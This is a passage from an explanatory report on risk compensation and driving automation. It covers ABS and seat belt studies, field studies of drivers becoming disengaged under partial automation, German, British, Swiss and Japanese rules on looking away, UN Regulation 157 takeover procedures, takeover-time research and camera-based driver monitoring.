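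Peltzman analyzed trends in published death figures, adjusting for economic and other variables. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) describes Peltzman as arguing that more deaths outside cars had cancelled out the lives saved inside them. Robertson adds that several other researchers had found that seat belts and safer designs substantially reduced deaths among occupants.

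Later economists used similar methods and got different answers. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. *Buckle up or slow down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1993) found a partial offset that was large enough to matter but imprecisely estimated.

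These disagreements all arise because measuring the effect of a national rule requires estimating how many people would have died without it, and modest changes to that estimate can change the result from full offset to no offset. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) point out that most tests had found offsetting behaviour but had used aggregate data. Researchers can't tell from a national total whether the drivers who got the safer cars were the ones who drove worse.

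### Taxis with anti-lock brakes

Aschenbrenner and Biehl ran a much better test at a taxi company in Munich, described in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They randomly assigned drivers to cars with and without anti-lock brakes (ABS), which stop the wheels from locking under hard braking so the driver can still steer. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment should have spread careful and careless drivers about evenly between the two groups.

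The cars with ABS had slightly more accidents, though the difference was not statistically significant. Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Belgian road safety research centre, reports in its review of the research that drivers with ABS went faster, cut corners more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and more often got into situations where somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. Another year of records from the same company again showed no difference in the overall accident rate, but the ABS taxis had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most.

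This is the best evidence here for full offset, because the researchers observed both the riskier driving and the missing safety benefit. But nobody can observe how many accidents ABS would have prevented if the drivers had not changed their behavior, and if it would have prevented very few, there was little safety benefit to offset. Aschenbrenner and Biehl also list six ways drivers compensated, including inattentive driving by people who felt safer. In that case compensation and complacency are hard to separate even in principle, because feeling protected led the drivers to stop paying attention.

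Ordinary drivers may not react as the taxi drivers did. Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speed of passing cars at several sites in Ohio and used license plates to identify those with ABS. Cars with ABS were slightly faster on average at each site, but the difference was not significant. The researchers concluded that drivers were not adapting to ABS in everyday traffic, and that something else must explain why cars with ABS ran off the road more often.

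That conclusion goes too far, because they measured only speed. In a study of Oslo taxis that Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reviews, drivers with ABS followed the vehicle ahead at 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for drivers without it. A speed gun would have missed this. (The Oslo drivers were not randomly assigned, so drivers who like to follow closely may simply have ended up in the newer cars.)

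A national telephone survey from the same NHTSA programme suggests another explanation. Many drivers did not know what ABS did, or even whether their own car had it, so they could not have compensated for it. Taxi drivers brake all day and would soon notice the difference. In a Canadian experiment with 81 people, those who had seen what ABS could do drove faster round a curve and accelerated harder than those who had not. If compensation depends on awareness, automated driving should produce more of it than ABS did, because any driver will notice that the car is steering.

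### Seat belt laws

*The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) covers all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. States adopted belt laws at different times, so Cohen and Einav could compare states that had just passed one with states that had not.

Cohen and Einav looked only at the part of belt use that seat belt laws had caused, and found that a 10% rise in use reduced deaths among car occupants by about 1.3%. A simple comparison instead links higher belt use with more occupant deaths, presumably because people are likelier to buckle up where the roads are dangerous. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists did not change significantly, so there was no clear sign of risk compensation. A smaller check on the number of accidents in 17 states also found no significant effect.

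The lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out modest compensation, but the data make a full offset very unlikely. Deaths among people outside cars fell by an estimated 0.4% for each 10% rise in belt use, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of nearly 3% to a rise of nearly 2%. In those years, about 35,000 occupants and 5,000 other people died annually. Even at the unfavourable end of the interval, a 10% rise in belt use would have caused roughly 100 deaths outside cars while preventing about 450 inside them.

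The benefit to occupants has also held up. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful 2023 replication by Anderson and colleagues, which linked the stricter kind of belt law to 5 to 9% fewer occupant deaths.

Other belt studies did find a partial offset. After Britain's law took effect in 1983, Harvey and Durbin estimated that casualties among car drivers fell by 23%, while deaths rose by 7.8% among pedestrians and 13.4% among cyclists. They noted that other factors might explain the rise. In a Dutch experiment, Janssen made people who normally drove unbelted wear a belt on a 105 km motorway route, and they drove faster. The review by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid covers both studies. The Dutch result is stronger evidence than the British one because it compares the same people with and without a belt,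 but driving somewhat faster falls far short of cancelling the belt's benefit.

### Does risk return to a fixed level?

Risk homeostasis theory predicts that, in the long run, people fully offset every safety measure that doesn't change how much risk they are willing to take. The Munich taxi results fit that prediction, but the evidence on seat belt laws doesn't, and that should be enough to reject a theory that allows no exceptions. Wilde's partial defence was that the theory concerns accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, rather than per kilometre. If safer cars lead people to drive further, risk per head can stay the same while each trip becomes safer. But people also gain the extra travel, so it would be odd to call the safer cars a failure.

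The pandemic allowed a cleaner test, because researchers could measure both how safe people felt and what they did. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) had experimenters, who sometimes wore a mask, stop more than 4,500 pedestrians in Paris to ask for directions. Pedestrians stood 1 to 4 cm closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In virtual reality, 64 volunteers approached masked characters 12 to 18% more closely. The volunteers who thought the mask reduced their risk the most moved closest, and those who saw no difference in risk didn't detectably change their distance.

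So people did take more risk because they felt safer, but the added risk was far less than the risk the mask removed. Aranguren and colleagues put their results into a model of contagion. Even when they assumed that a mask only halves the risk and that people move much closer than they really did, they found that the mask left people better protected.

An average can also hide large differences between people. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used a year of national data from Israel and found more speeding tickets among cars with safety systems. Once the analysis took parking tickets into account, the link held only for cars that also had parking tickets. People who already ignore rules may be the ones who compensate, or they may buy different cars. A single year of records can't rule out the second explanation. The distinction matters less to a regulator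 than it seems, because a small group of reckless users can cause much of the harm after rules are relaxed, even if most people behave as before.

### A month with partial automation

The best field evidence on driving automation comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They lent cars to volunteers for a month and filmed them driving. None of the cars had automation above Level 2, so every driver had a duty to watch the road throughout.

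IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers ten people who drove a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, which keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the one in front. IIHS first reported that the drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, after a month with the system as at the start. It later found errors in the coding of the video, recoded all the Volvo footage, and raised the figure to more than three times. The drivers were also 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. Without the starting rate, that could mean a rise from 0.1% of the time to 1.7%, or from 3% to 51%.

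Adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and distance but leaves the steering to the driver, seemed to have a different effect. In the original analysis, Volvo drivers were less likely to be disengaged when using it than when driving manually. Ten other volunteers drove a Range Rover that had only adaptive cruise control. They looked at or picked up their phones more often when using it, but did not text more as they grew used to it. A different effect is plausible because a driver who still has to steer can't look away for long. But the evidence is thin. Only four of the ten Volvo drivers were still using cruise control on its own once they knew both systems, these findings predate the correction, and IIHS dropped the Range Rover group from the revised analysis because its data had not gone through the same checks.

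A follow-up tested whether the Volvo result would hold for other drivers and newer software. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, analysed groups of ten, ten and nine people. By the second half of the month, they were more likely to be distracted or to drive hands-free with Pilot Assist than when driving manually. In the first two groups, this behaviour increased from the first half of the month to the second. The third group was highly distracted throughout, spending more than 30% of its time with Pilot Assist on distracting activities.

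Unlike the first group, the third group drove cars with updated lane-centring and attention reminders. For this group, the researchers also recruited people who did a lot of motorway driving, where the system works best. Either difference could explain why its members were distracted so soon. If the explanation is motorway driving, a trial designed to detect drivers growing careless over several weeks could miss the problem, because the most frequent users may be careless from the start.

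Tesla drivers adapted to the car's attention monitoring. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes 14 people who had never used partial automation before driving a 2020 Model 3 for a month. The car measured attention only by the turning force on the steering wheel. If it detected none, it displayed a reminder, then sounded louder alarms, and finally came to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

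Over about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or roughly one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road and how to silence the reminder before it escalated. They also looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each warning.

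A company that tracked only escalations would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive. The number of reminders is also a poor measure of attention, because in about half of cases the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. There were only 16 lockouts, and one driver accounted for 12 of them.

These studies show that people disengage more with Level 2 automation than without it, and often more as they get used to it. It is less certain that this is risk compensation. The drivers may have felt safer and chosen to use their phones, but they may also have been bored, or have stopped checking a system that rarely failed. Drivers also choose when to switch the system on, and if they do so on easy stretches of road, some of the extra phone use would have happened there anyway. A glance at a phone may also be less dangerous while the car is steering,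 so tripling disengagement does not necessarily triple the risk.

### Insurance claims and crash reports

Crash data could show whether the disengagement cancels the technology's benefits. IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compared cars with partial automation to similar cars with only simpler safety features.

Nissan Rogues with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles than those without them, and BMWs and Minis with these features had 13% fewer. Adding partial automation brought no further statistically significant reduction in either group.

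Police reports from 17 states are more favourable to partial automation, but they probably overstate its benefit. Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, compared with 54% fewer for those with emergency braking, warnings and adaptive cruise control. The apparent benefit of partial automation was just as large on slow roads, where drivers had little reason to switch it on. It was also greatest in the dark, and the cars with automation were more likely to have good headlights, which probably explains part of the difference.

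A study could find no benefit because changes in drivers' behavior fully offset it, because the technology prevented few crashes to begin with, or because people hardly used it. Neither the claims nor the police reports record whether the system was on. If drivers use it for 10% of their miles, and it cuts crashes by 20% on those miles, total crashes fall by about 2%, which is hard to detect among thousands of minor claims such as parking dents. A 20% increase on those miles would be just as hard to detect.

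The vehicles were also five to eleven years old in 2024, and newer systems may do better or worse. Any effect on these cars, good or bad, was too small to stand out in the data. The results therefore don't support treating Level 2 as a safety feature, but they also show no visible surge in claims from the disengagement observed in the field studies.

### Separating the permission from the machine

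These field studies show what drivers do when automation makes it easy to look away but the rules still forbid it. None of the drivers had legal permission to look away, so the studies do not isolate the effect of granting it.

In the ideal natural experiment, people in two countries would drive the same car with the same software, and only one country would change its law to let drivers look away. Suppose the share of time with eyes off the road rises from 15% to 40% in that country and from 15% to 20% in the other. The five-point rise in the second country reflects growing familiarity with the car, or something else that affected both countries. The change in law accounts for the other 20 points of the first country's rise.

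The law now allows people to look away, so those 20 points would not count as erosion. To find erosion, researchers would have to make the same comparison for behavior the law still forbids or relies on. If missed takeover requests rose from 2% to 5% in the first country and from 2% to 3% in the second, the permission would account for two points of the first country's increase.

This experiment is hard to find in practice because carmakers usually introduce a more capable system when the law lets drivers look away, so the machine and the rule change together. Responsibility for accidents may move to the manufacturer at the same time, which could affect behaviour on its own. Researchers could separate the effect of the rule from that of the machine in a laboratory by giving everyone the same automation and telling a random half that they may read, but people in a simulator face no fine and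 no real crash.

Seat belt laws offer a surprisingly close comparison, because the legal duty changed while the belts in the cars stayed the same. In the late 1980s Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon each passed a belt law, repealed it and then reinstated it. According to Cohen and Einav, belt use fell drastically after the repeals and rose again as soon as the laws returned. The episodes were too short for a proper statistical analysis, but they suggest that a legal duty can change behaviour even when the technology doesn't. The size of the effect may be different for watching a road, which takes continuous effort, whereas fastening a belt takes a second.

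The same study also compares two levels of enforcement. A belt law raised use by about 11 percentage points where police could stop a car only for some other offence, and by about 22 where they could stop it for an unfastened belt alone. Looser enforcement can therefore make a duty much less effective even if the duty itself doesn't change, which is relevant to Tesla's decision to loosen its warnings.

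Reagan and colleagues' 2025 study has a little of this variation, because Volvo updated the attention reminders while the duty to watch stayed the same. But recruitment also changed, which spoils the comparison. Even without that change, the study would have measured the effect of the reminders rather than the effect of relaxing the duty.

The timing of a change in behaviour would also give a clue to its cause. Cohen and Einav found that belt laws had their full effect at once. If drivers began to look away on the day a law allowed it, the permission would be the likely cause. A slow rise over several weeks, as in the first two Volvo groups, would suggest growing trust in the machine. But the third Volvo group was distracted from the start without any permission, so an early jump among new users would prove little unless drivers in a country with the old rule behaved differently.

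## Permission to look away with a duty to take back control

Since 21 June 2017, German law has let drivers of suitably equipped cars stop watching the road, according to the law firm Ashurst's *In pole position*. For years nobody could use the permission, because no carmaker sold a qualifying car in Germany until Mercedes introduced its Drive Pilot, which heise online dates to 2022. The delay therefore gave no chance to study the permission separately from the technology.

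### What German law allows and requires

Section 1a of the Road Traffic Act, in Haufe's reprint, requires the car's system to handle the whole driving task, obey the traffic rules and let the driver override it at any moment. The system must also recognise when the driver has to take over and signal this early enough. Whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver, even while the car steers.

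Section 1b requires a driver who has turned away to stay alert enough to answer a takeover request. The driver must also take back control without delay when they notice, or must notice because of "obvious circumstances", that the conditions for using the system no longer hold.

The German law does not specify how many seconds "without delay" allows. Stephan Appt, a lawyer commenting in Pinsent Masons' *Germany introduces law permitting automated vehicles*, asked in 2017 what the phrase would mean in practice, and assumed that drivers could not sleep. German civil law defines the same term (*unverzüglich*) as "without culpable hesitation". If courts apply that definition here, a driver who spends three seconds checking the mirrors before taking the wheel has obeyed the law.

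The Act also requires the transport ministry to evaluate the new rules scientifically after the end of 2019. Researchers in 2020 would have had no owners of Level 3 cars to observe.

### Similar rules in other countries

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a "user-in-charge", the person in the driving seat while an approved self-driving feature is on. According to the Department for Transport's December 2025 call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, this person need not look at the road and may use the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a transition demand (the British term for a takeover request). They may not use a mobile phone, and they must be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat.

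Under section 49 of the Act, in *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), a user-in-charge who climbs into the back keeps the legal duties until somebody else takes over or the feature turns off. The user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives, but loses this immunity if they don't respond to a valid transition demand before it expires.

Nobody in Britain is legally a user-in-charge yet. Section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which defines the term, did not take effect when the Act passed, and the law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027. In the meantime, the government can list cars as self-driving under a 2018 law, but that law is about insurance, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

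Under Switzerland's Ordinance on Automated Driving, in force since 1 March 2025, drivers with an approved system may let go of the wheel on motorways and need not monitor constantly, as long as they stay ready to take over. Japan went further than Britain on phones when it changed its Road Traffic Act in April 2020. While the system is driving within its approved conditions, the usual ban on holding a phone or staring at a screen does not apply, provided the driver can take over at once.

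| Country | What the driver may do | What the driver must still do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Turn away from the traffic and the controls | Take over when the car asks or obvious circumstances require it | In force since 2017 |
| Britain | Look away and use the built-in screen, but not a phone | Stay awake, sober and in the seat, and take over in the time allowed | Passed in 2024, user-in-charge rules not yet in use |
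| Switzerland | Let go of the wheel and stop monitoring constantly on motorways | Stay ready to take over | In force since March 2025 |
| Japan | Look at a screen or hold a phone | Be able to take over at once | In force since April 2020 |

A sleeping driver would break the rules in all four countries. The countries disagree about phones, and experiments can help to resolve that question. In December 2025, a year and a half after Parliament created the duty, the British government was still calling for evidence on a driver's ability "to safely resume control after disengagement from driving tasks".

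### A takeover under UN Regulation 157, step by step

National law sets what drivers may do, while an international technical rule, Regulation 157, governs how the car must hand control back. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It covers automated lane keeping on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

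The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out this sequence:

1. The car issues a takeover request, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. For something it knows about in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must ask early enough to stop before getting there if nobody responds. For something unexpected, such as roadworks or a fallen load, it must ask as soon as it detects the problem. If the driver is watching a film on the built-in screen, the film stops.
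2. The car keeps driving. It may slow down, but normally may not stop.
3. After four seconds at the latest, the warning escalates. From then on it must include something the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary.
4. The driver takes hold of the wheel. The system switches off if it can confirm that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking mainly at the road ahead or in the mirrors. It may not switch to a Level 2 system that goes on steering, which might leave the driver unsure who is in control.
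5. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a stopping manoeuvre, ten seconds after the request at the earliest. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, aiming to brake no harder than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over at any point. Once the car has stopped, the system stays off until somebody restarts the engine.

The Department for Transport describes the ten seconds as a de facto international benchmark and a minimum that the driver must get. But the regulation allows the car to start the stopping manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure of the vehicle or the system, so the driver may then have less than ten seconds to take over.

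A car at 60 km/h travels 16.7 metres per second, so it covers about 167 m in ten seconds. At 130 km/h it covers about 361 m. If it then brakes steadily at 4 m/s², it needs a further *v*²/8 metres to stop, where *v* is the speed in metres per second:

| Speed | Distance before the warning must escalate (4 s) | Distance before the stopping manoeuvre (10 s) | Braking distance | Total, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
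| 60 km/h | 67 m | 167 m | 35 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 106 m | 264 m | 87 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 144 m | 361 m | 163 m | 525 m |

These figures are based on the assumption that the car doesn't slow down until the stopping manoeuvre starts. If so, a car at 130 km/h has to prompt the driver to take over at least half a kilometre before a planned exit.

The original 2020 text allowed a maximum of 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised this to 130 km/h, but only for cars that can change lanes during the stopping manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. A car limited to 60 km/h may stop in its lane, which is less dangerous in a traffic jam, where the vehicles behind are also moving slowly, than in fast traffic. Even a car that can change lanes may have to stop in its own if moving over isn't safe.

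A car under Regulation 157 must check whether the driver is available, unlike a Level 2 car that measures only the force on the steering wheel. It issues a takeover request if the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second. It must also detect at least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, that the driver has been available within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it must give a warning, which must become a takeover request within 15 seconds.

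Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the last check. If the manufacturer uses all the time the rule allows, 30 seconds pass before the warning, 15 more before the request, and at least another ten before the car begins to stop. In those 55 seconds a car at 130 km/h travels about 2 km. The system controls the car the whole way, but nobody is available to step in if it makes a mistake that it fails to detect.

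The regulation requires the system to handle most emergencies without relying on the driver. The system must brake or steer by itself when a collision is imminent, be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. The driver's remaining duty is mostly to take over, with some notice, when the system is about to reach its limits, which is a smaller duty than being ready to prevent a crash.

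### The 2026 rules drop the fixed number

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted broader rules for automated driving systems, including cars with no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but as of December 2026 they have not. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. In an AFP report carried by CTV News, a UN official said to expect the rules to take effect in January 2027.

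The new rules distinguish systems that need somebody to take over from systems that don't, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security company AUTOCRYPT. A system that does must check that the person is ready before it hands over control, and bring the car to a safe state if they don't respond. But the draft the Department for Transport describes sets no minimum takeover time. The manufacturer must justify its own figure in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The rest of the regulation also relies more on company safety management and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

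There are good reasons to drop a single minimum time, since ten seconds may be plenty in a slow traffic jam and too little for somebody who has spent an hour watching a film at 130 km/h. However, a regulator can check a fixed minimum with a stopwatch, whereas judging a safety case depends on judging how well the manufacturer understands people. The British government asked in its call for evidence whether to set its own minimum and, if so, what it should be.

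### How quickly people take over

The third premise of the erosion argument is that a disengaged person cannot perform the remaining duty. Researchers have tested this many times, mostly in driving simulators.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, well under the ten seconds in Regulation 157. People were slower when they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment.

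That last finding suggests the average may be too optimistic for real roads. A participant who took back control ten minutes ago is expecting another request, but an owner who hasn't had one in weeks may not be.

An average also doesn't show how slow the slowest drivers are, and they matter most for safety. Zhang and colleagues combined averages for groups of drivers, which ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. In groups with longer averages, drivers' times also tended to vary more. So a task that delays the typical driver by a second may delay the slowest by much more.

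In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive on a simulated motorway and take back control from the automation when asked, with no hazard ahead and no deadline. The typical driver took about 4.5 seconds with nothing else to do and about 6 seconds when reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

Under Regulation 157, the slowest of these drivers could have found the car already stopping. But the experiment probably exaggerates how often this would happen. Nobody had any reason to hurry, and taking 20 seconds to resume control when nothing is wrong may even be sensible. A warning that becomes more insistent after four seconds would also have prompted some of the slow drivers to respond sooner.

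### Why a fast response can be a poor one

Most takeover times measure how long a person takes to first grip the wheel, steer or brake. People can do this almost by reflex, before they know what is happening on the road. It takes longer to work out which lanes are free, how fast the car behind is approaching and why the system asked for help.

In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle ahead. Drivers with less notice reacted sooner, but their responses were generally worse. Judged by reaction time alone, the five-second warning would have looked better.

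Steering can stay unsteady long after the driver has taken over. In *Transition to manual*, a simulator study by Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. A car at 130 km/h covers more than a kilometre in that time. Unsteady steering probably won't cause a crash on an empty road, but the same driver has little room for error in heavy traffic or roadworks.

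This is a problem for how Regulation 157 ends a takeover. The system can switch off as soon as the driver holds the wheel and looks at the road. A driver who does so after two seconds gives up at least eight seconds of automated driving (about 289 m at 130 km/h) that they could have spent checking the mirrors. A driver who looks around first and takes the wheel after seven seconds would have a slower reaction time but might well be safer.

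The British Act has a better aim. According to the Department for Transport, the transition period exists so that the user-in-charge can regain awareness of the situation before taking control, and the car must continue to drive safely and legally until the period ends. Drivers may not use that time, because an alarm encourages people to grab the wheel. They may need training to look first, and the department asked whether users-in-charge should have special training.

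### Phones, books and sleep

What a driver is doing before a request to take back control affects how well they respond. *Effects of Non-Driving Related Task Modalities on Takeover Performance in Highly Automated Driving* (Wandtner, Schömig and Schmidt, 2018) compared several versions of a similar task. Drivers who held a tablet, which they had to put down before they could take the wheel, did worst. Drivers who did the task by listening and speaking did about as well as those with no task.

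This supports Britain's distinction between a built-in screen and a phone better than it supports Japan's permission to hold a phone. The car can switch off its own screen, which removes the temptation to finish watching a scene, and the driver's hands are already free. The car can't switch off a phone. But it can't switch off a paperback either, and a paperback also occupies the hands, so concern about takeover performance doesn't seem to justify allowing books while banning phones. Separate arguments for a ban are that a phone may be more absorbing and that police can't easily tell whether its user has the self-driving feature on.

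Sleep is worse than any of these. People are often groggy for a while after waking, which researchers call sleep inertia. In *Sleep in highly automated driving*, Wörle, Metz and colleagues (2020) woke drivers in a simulator and asked them to take over. The drivers reacted more slowly and drove less well than when they had been awake. A loud alarm can wake most people within ten seconds, but it can't clear the grogginess that quickly.

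The evidence therefore contradicts the third premise in its general form. Most people who are awake, seated and busy with something they can drop resume driving within ten seconds if the car keeps driving in the meantime, although they drive less steadily for a while afterwards. The premise is much more plausible for sleeping drivers, for sudden failures that leave no time to respond, and for failures the system doesn't detect, because the driver then gets no request to take over.

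Simulator studies could make drivers seem either more or less attentive than they are on the road. Participants can't get hurt, which may make them careless, but they also know that researchers are watching and that something is likely to happen. Few experiments last long enough for someone to become as relaxed as a car owner is after six months of uneventful commuting.

### Can "obvious circumstances" bind someone who isn't looking?

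The second German duty covers those unannounced failures. The driver must take over, even without a request, if obvious circumstances show that the system should no longer be in use. This is difficult to reconcile with the right to turn away, because a driver reading an email won't find a roadworks sign as obvious as one watching the road would.

The duty makes sense if "obvious" means obvious to a person who is lawfully looking elsewhere. Such a person can still hear a tyre burst or other drivers' horns, feel the car brake hard for no apparent reason, and smell smoke. Similarly, under SAE's standard for the levels of driving automation, the person at Level 3 must respond to evident failures in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre, as well as to takeover requests.

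One practical argument for this duty is that a system can only alert the driver to problems it detects, and people often notice things that sensors miss. It would be strange to excuse a driver who heard a loud bang, felt the car pull to one side and went back to their book. The duty also places little burden on the driver, since it doesn't require them to keep checking the road.

But the German wording goes beyond noises and smells. The driver must also recognise when the conditions for the system's *intended use*, which the manufacturer sets, no longer hold. Appt warned that drivers could hardly follow such limits reliably if they differed from one car to the next. For example, if a system may not operate in heavy rain, the driver has to know this, notice the rain, and judge whether it is heavy enough to count. This means monitoring the conditions, which is close to the duty the law was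 supposed to lift.

Hindsight makes the problem worse because, after a crash, a court knows which of many sounds and movements mattered, and it may seem obvious that the driver should have reacted. Appt expected the courts to work out how the duty to take back control fits with the freedom to look away, and thought the uncertainty could trouble early buyers. Courts have had little opportunity to settle the question because so few of these cars are on the road.

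The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission chose differently in their joint report *Automated Vehicles* (2022), on which the British Act is based. They thought a car should count as self-driving only if it is safe when the person inside responds to nothing except a clear and timely transition demand. People who have stopped driving are bad at noticing when they are needed, so a car that depends on their noticing isn't really driving itself.

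The Act follows this closely. The user-in-charge loses immunity for the car's driving only after a transition demand has ended, with narrow exceptions such as tampering with the equipment. Even after that, they keep it if an offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond. The Act's duty about obvious dangers applies when the feature is switched on, while the person is still driving and has every reason to be looking. It is an offence to use the car if a careful and competent user would have found it obvious at that moment that the car's condition made this dangerous.

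The British rule is better for somebody reading or watching a film because it requires only what that person can do. But a user-in-charge who hears the tyre burst and ignores it may have committed no driving offence, and safety then depends on the car detecting the problem. Germany could keep most of the benefit of its rule by limiting it to signs that a person can hear, feel or smell without watching the road.

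### Why the cars disappeared from the showroom

BMW introduced a €6,000 Level 3 option for the 7 Series in March 2024. It worked only on motorways, at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes had permission to go up to 95 km/h from the end of 2024, still well below the UN limit and normal motorway speeds. Both companies then dropped the option from their revised models for lack of demand, as heise online reported.

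electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* adds a second reason, the cost of the technology, in particular the laser sensors (lidar), but this is the outlet's own explanation and not a quotation from BMW. The two reasons are connected in any case. Few people will pay €6,000 for permission to read in traffic jams, and a small number of buyers makes the sensors more expensive per car.

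BMW's replacement is a hands-free Level 2 system that works at up to 130 km/h, and electrive expects it to cost about €1,450. The law has not changed, but buyers of these cars must watch the road again because the more permissive system was useful on so few journeys. Nothing in these reports suggests that either company withdrew its system because drivers had failed to take over.

### Too few kilometres to count crashes

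There is no known pattern of crashes under the German rule, but the fleet was too small for that to prove the rule works. Japan's fleet was even smaller, since Honda offered only 100 Level 3 Legend cars for lease, starting in 2021.

An invented example shows how little such a fleet can reveal. Suppose 5,000 cars each drive 1,000 km a year with the Level 3 system on, for a total of 5 million km. Suppose also that human drivers on the same roads have one injury crash every 10 million km. A system exactly as safe as those drivers would then have half a crash a year on average:

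| True crash rate of the system | Average crashes per year | Chance of no crash in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the human rate | 0.25 | 78% | 22% |
| Same as human drivers | 0.5 | 61% | 39% |
| Twice the human rate | 1 | 37% | 63% |

Even if the system were twice as dangerous as human drivers, it would be quite likely to go a year without a crash. One crash in a year would probably make the news, but it would not be unusual for a system safer than human drivers. When no crashes occur, a common rule of thumb puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate at three divided by the distance driven. After five years and 25 million km without a crash, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per 10 million km, which is 20% above the human rate.

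Crashes are also a poor measure of how well drivers fulfill their remaining duty to take back control. Most crashes would have nothing to do with a takeover, and if a driver ignores a takeover request, the car will usually stop safely.

Takeovers are far more common than crashes, and Regulation 157 requires every car to record how the system and the driver interact. If the cars in the example requested a takeover every 50 km, they would make 100,000 requests a year. If drivers missed 1% of them, there would be about 1,000 missed takeovers, enough to see whether the rate rises as owners get used to the system and whether it is higher at 95 km/h than at 60. A regulator that collected these records could learn within a year whether drivers still respond to requests, long before there were enough crashes to tell.

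## When the written duty stays but the car stops enforcing it

Like all Level 2 drivers, people using BMW's hands-free system must watch the road the whole time. In practice, a camera and a timer determine how long they can look away before the car warns them. If the first warning comes after five seconds, drivers soon learn that they can look at a phone for four seconds without triggering it.

A manufacturer can therefore change how much drivers watch the road by updating the car's software, even though the law stays the same. A police force could similarly change how fast people drive by announcing that it would ignore speeding of up to 20 mph over the limit.

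### How a driver monitoring system works

A driver monitoring system uses sensors, usually including a camera, to estimate whether a driver is paying attention, and it issues warnings when the driver seems not to be. Many earlier systems, like the one in the IIHS's Tesla study, measured only the turning force on the steering wheel.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it cannot make rules. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the camera-based system in a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E. It works like this when BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, is on:

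1. A camera on the steering column films the driver's eyes and head, and software estimates where the driver is looking. Only the windshield counts as attentive.
2. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a warning on the instrument display and hears a chime. A driver who is looking at that display gets only the visual warning at first, and the chime follows three seconds later.
3. If the driver still doesn't look up, the alerts become more urgent, with a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel.
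4. If that fails too, the car brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if the lane lines aren't visible.

As a last step, Tesla's system also locks the driver out of Autopilot.

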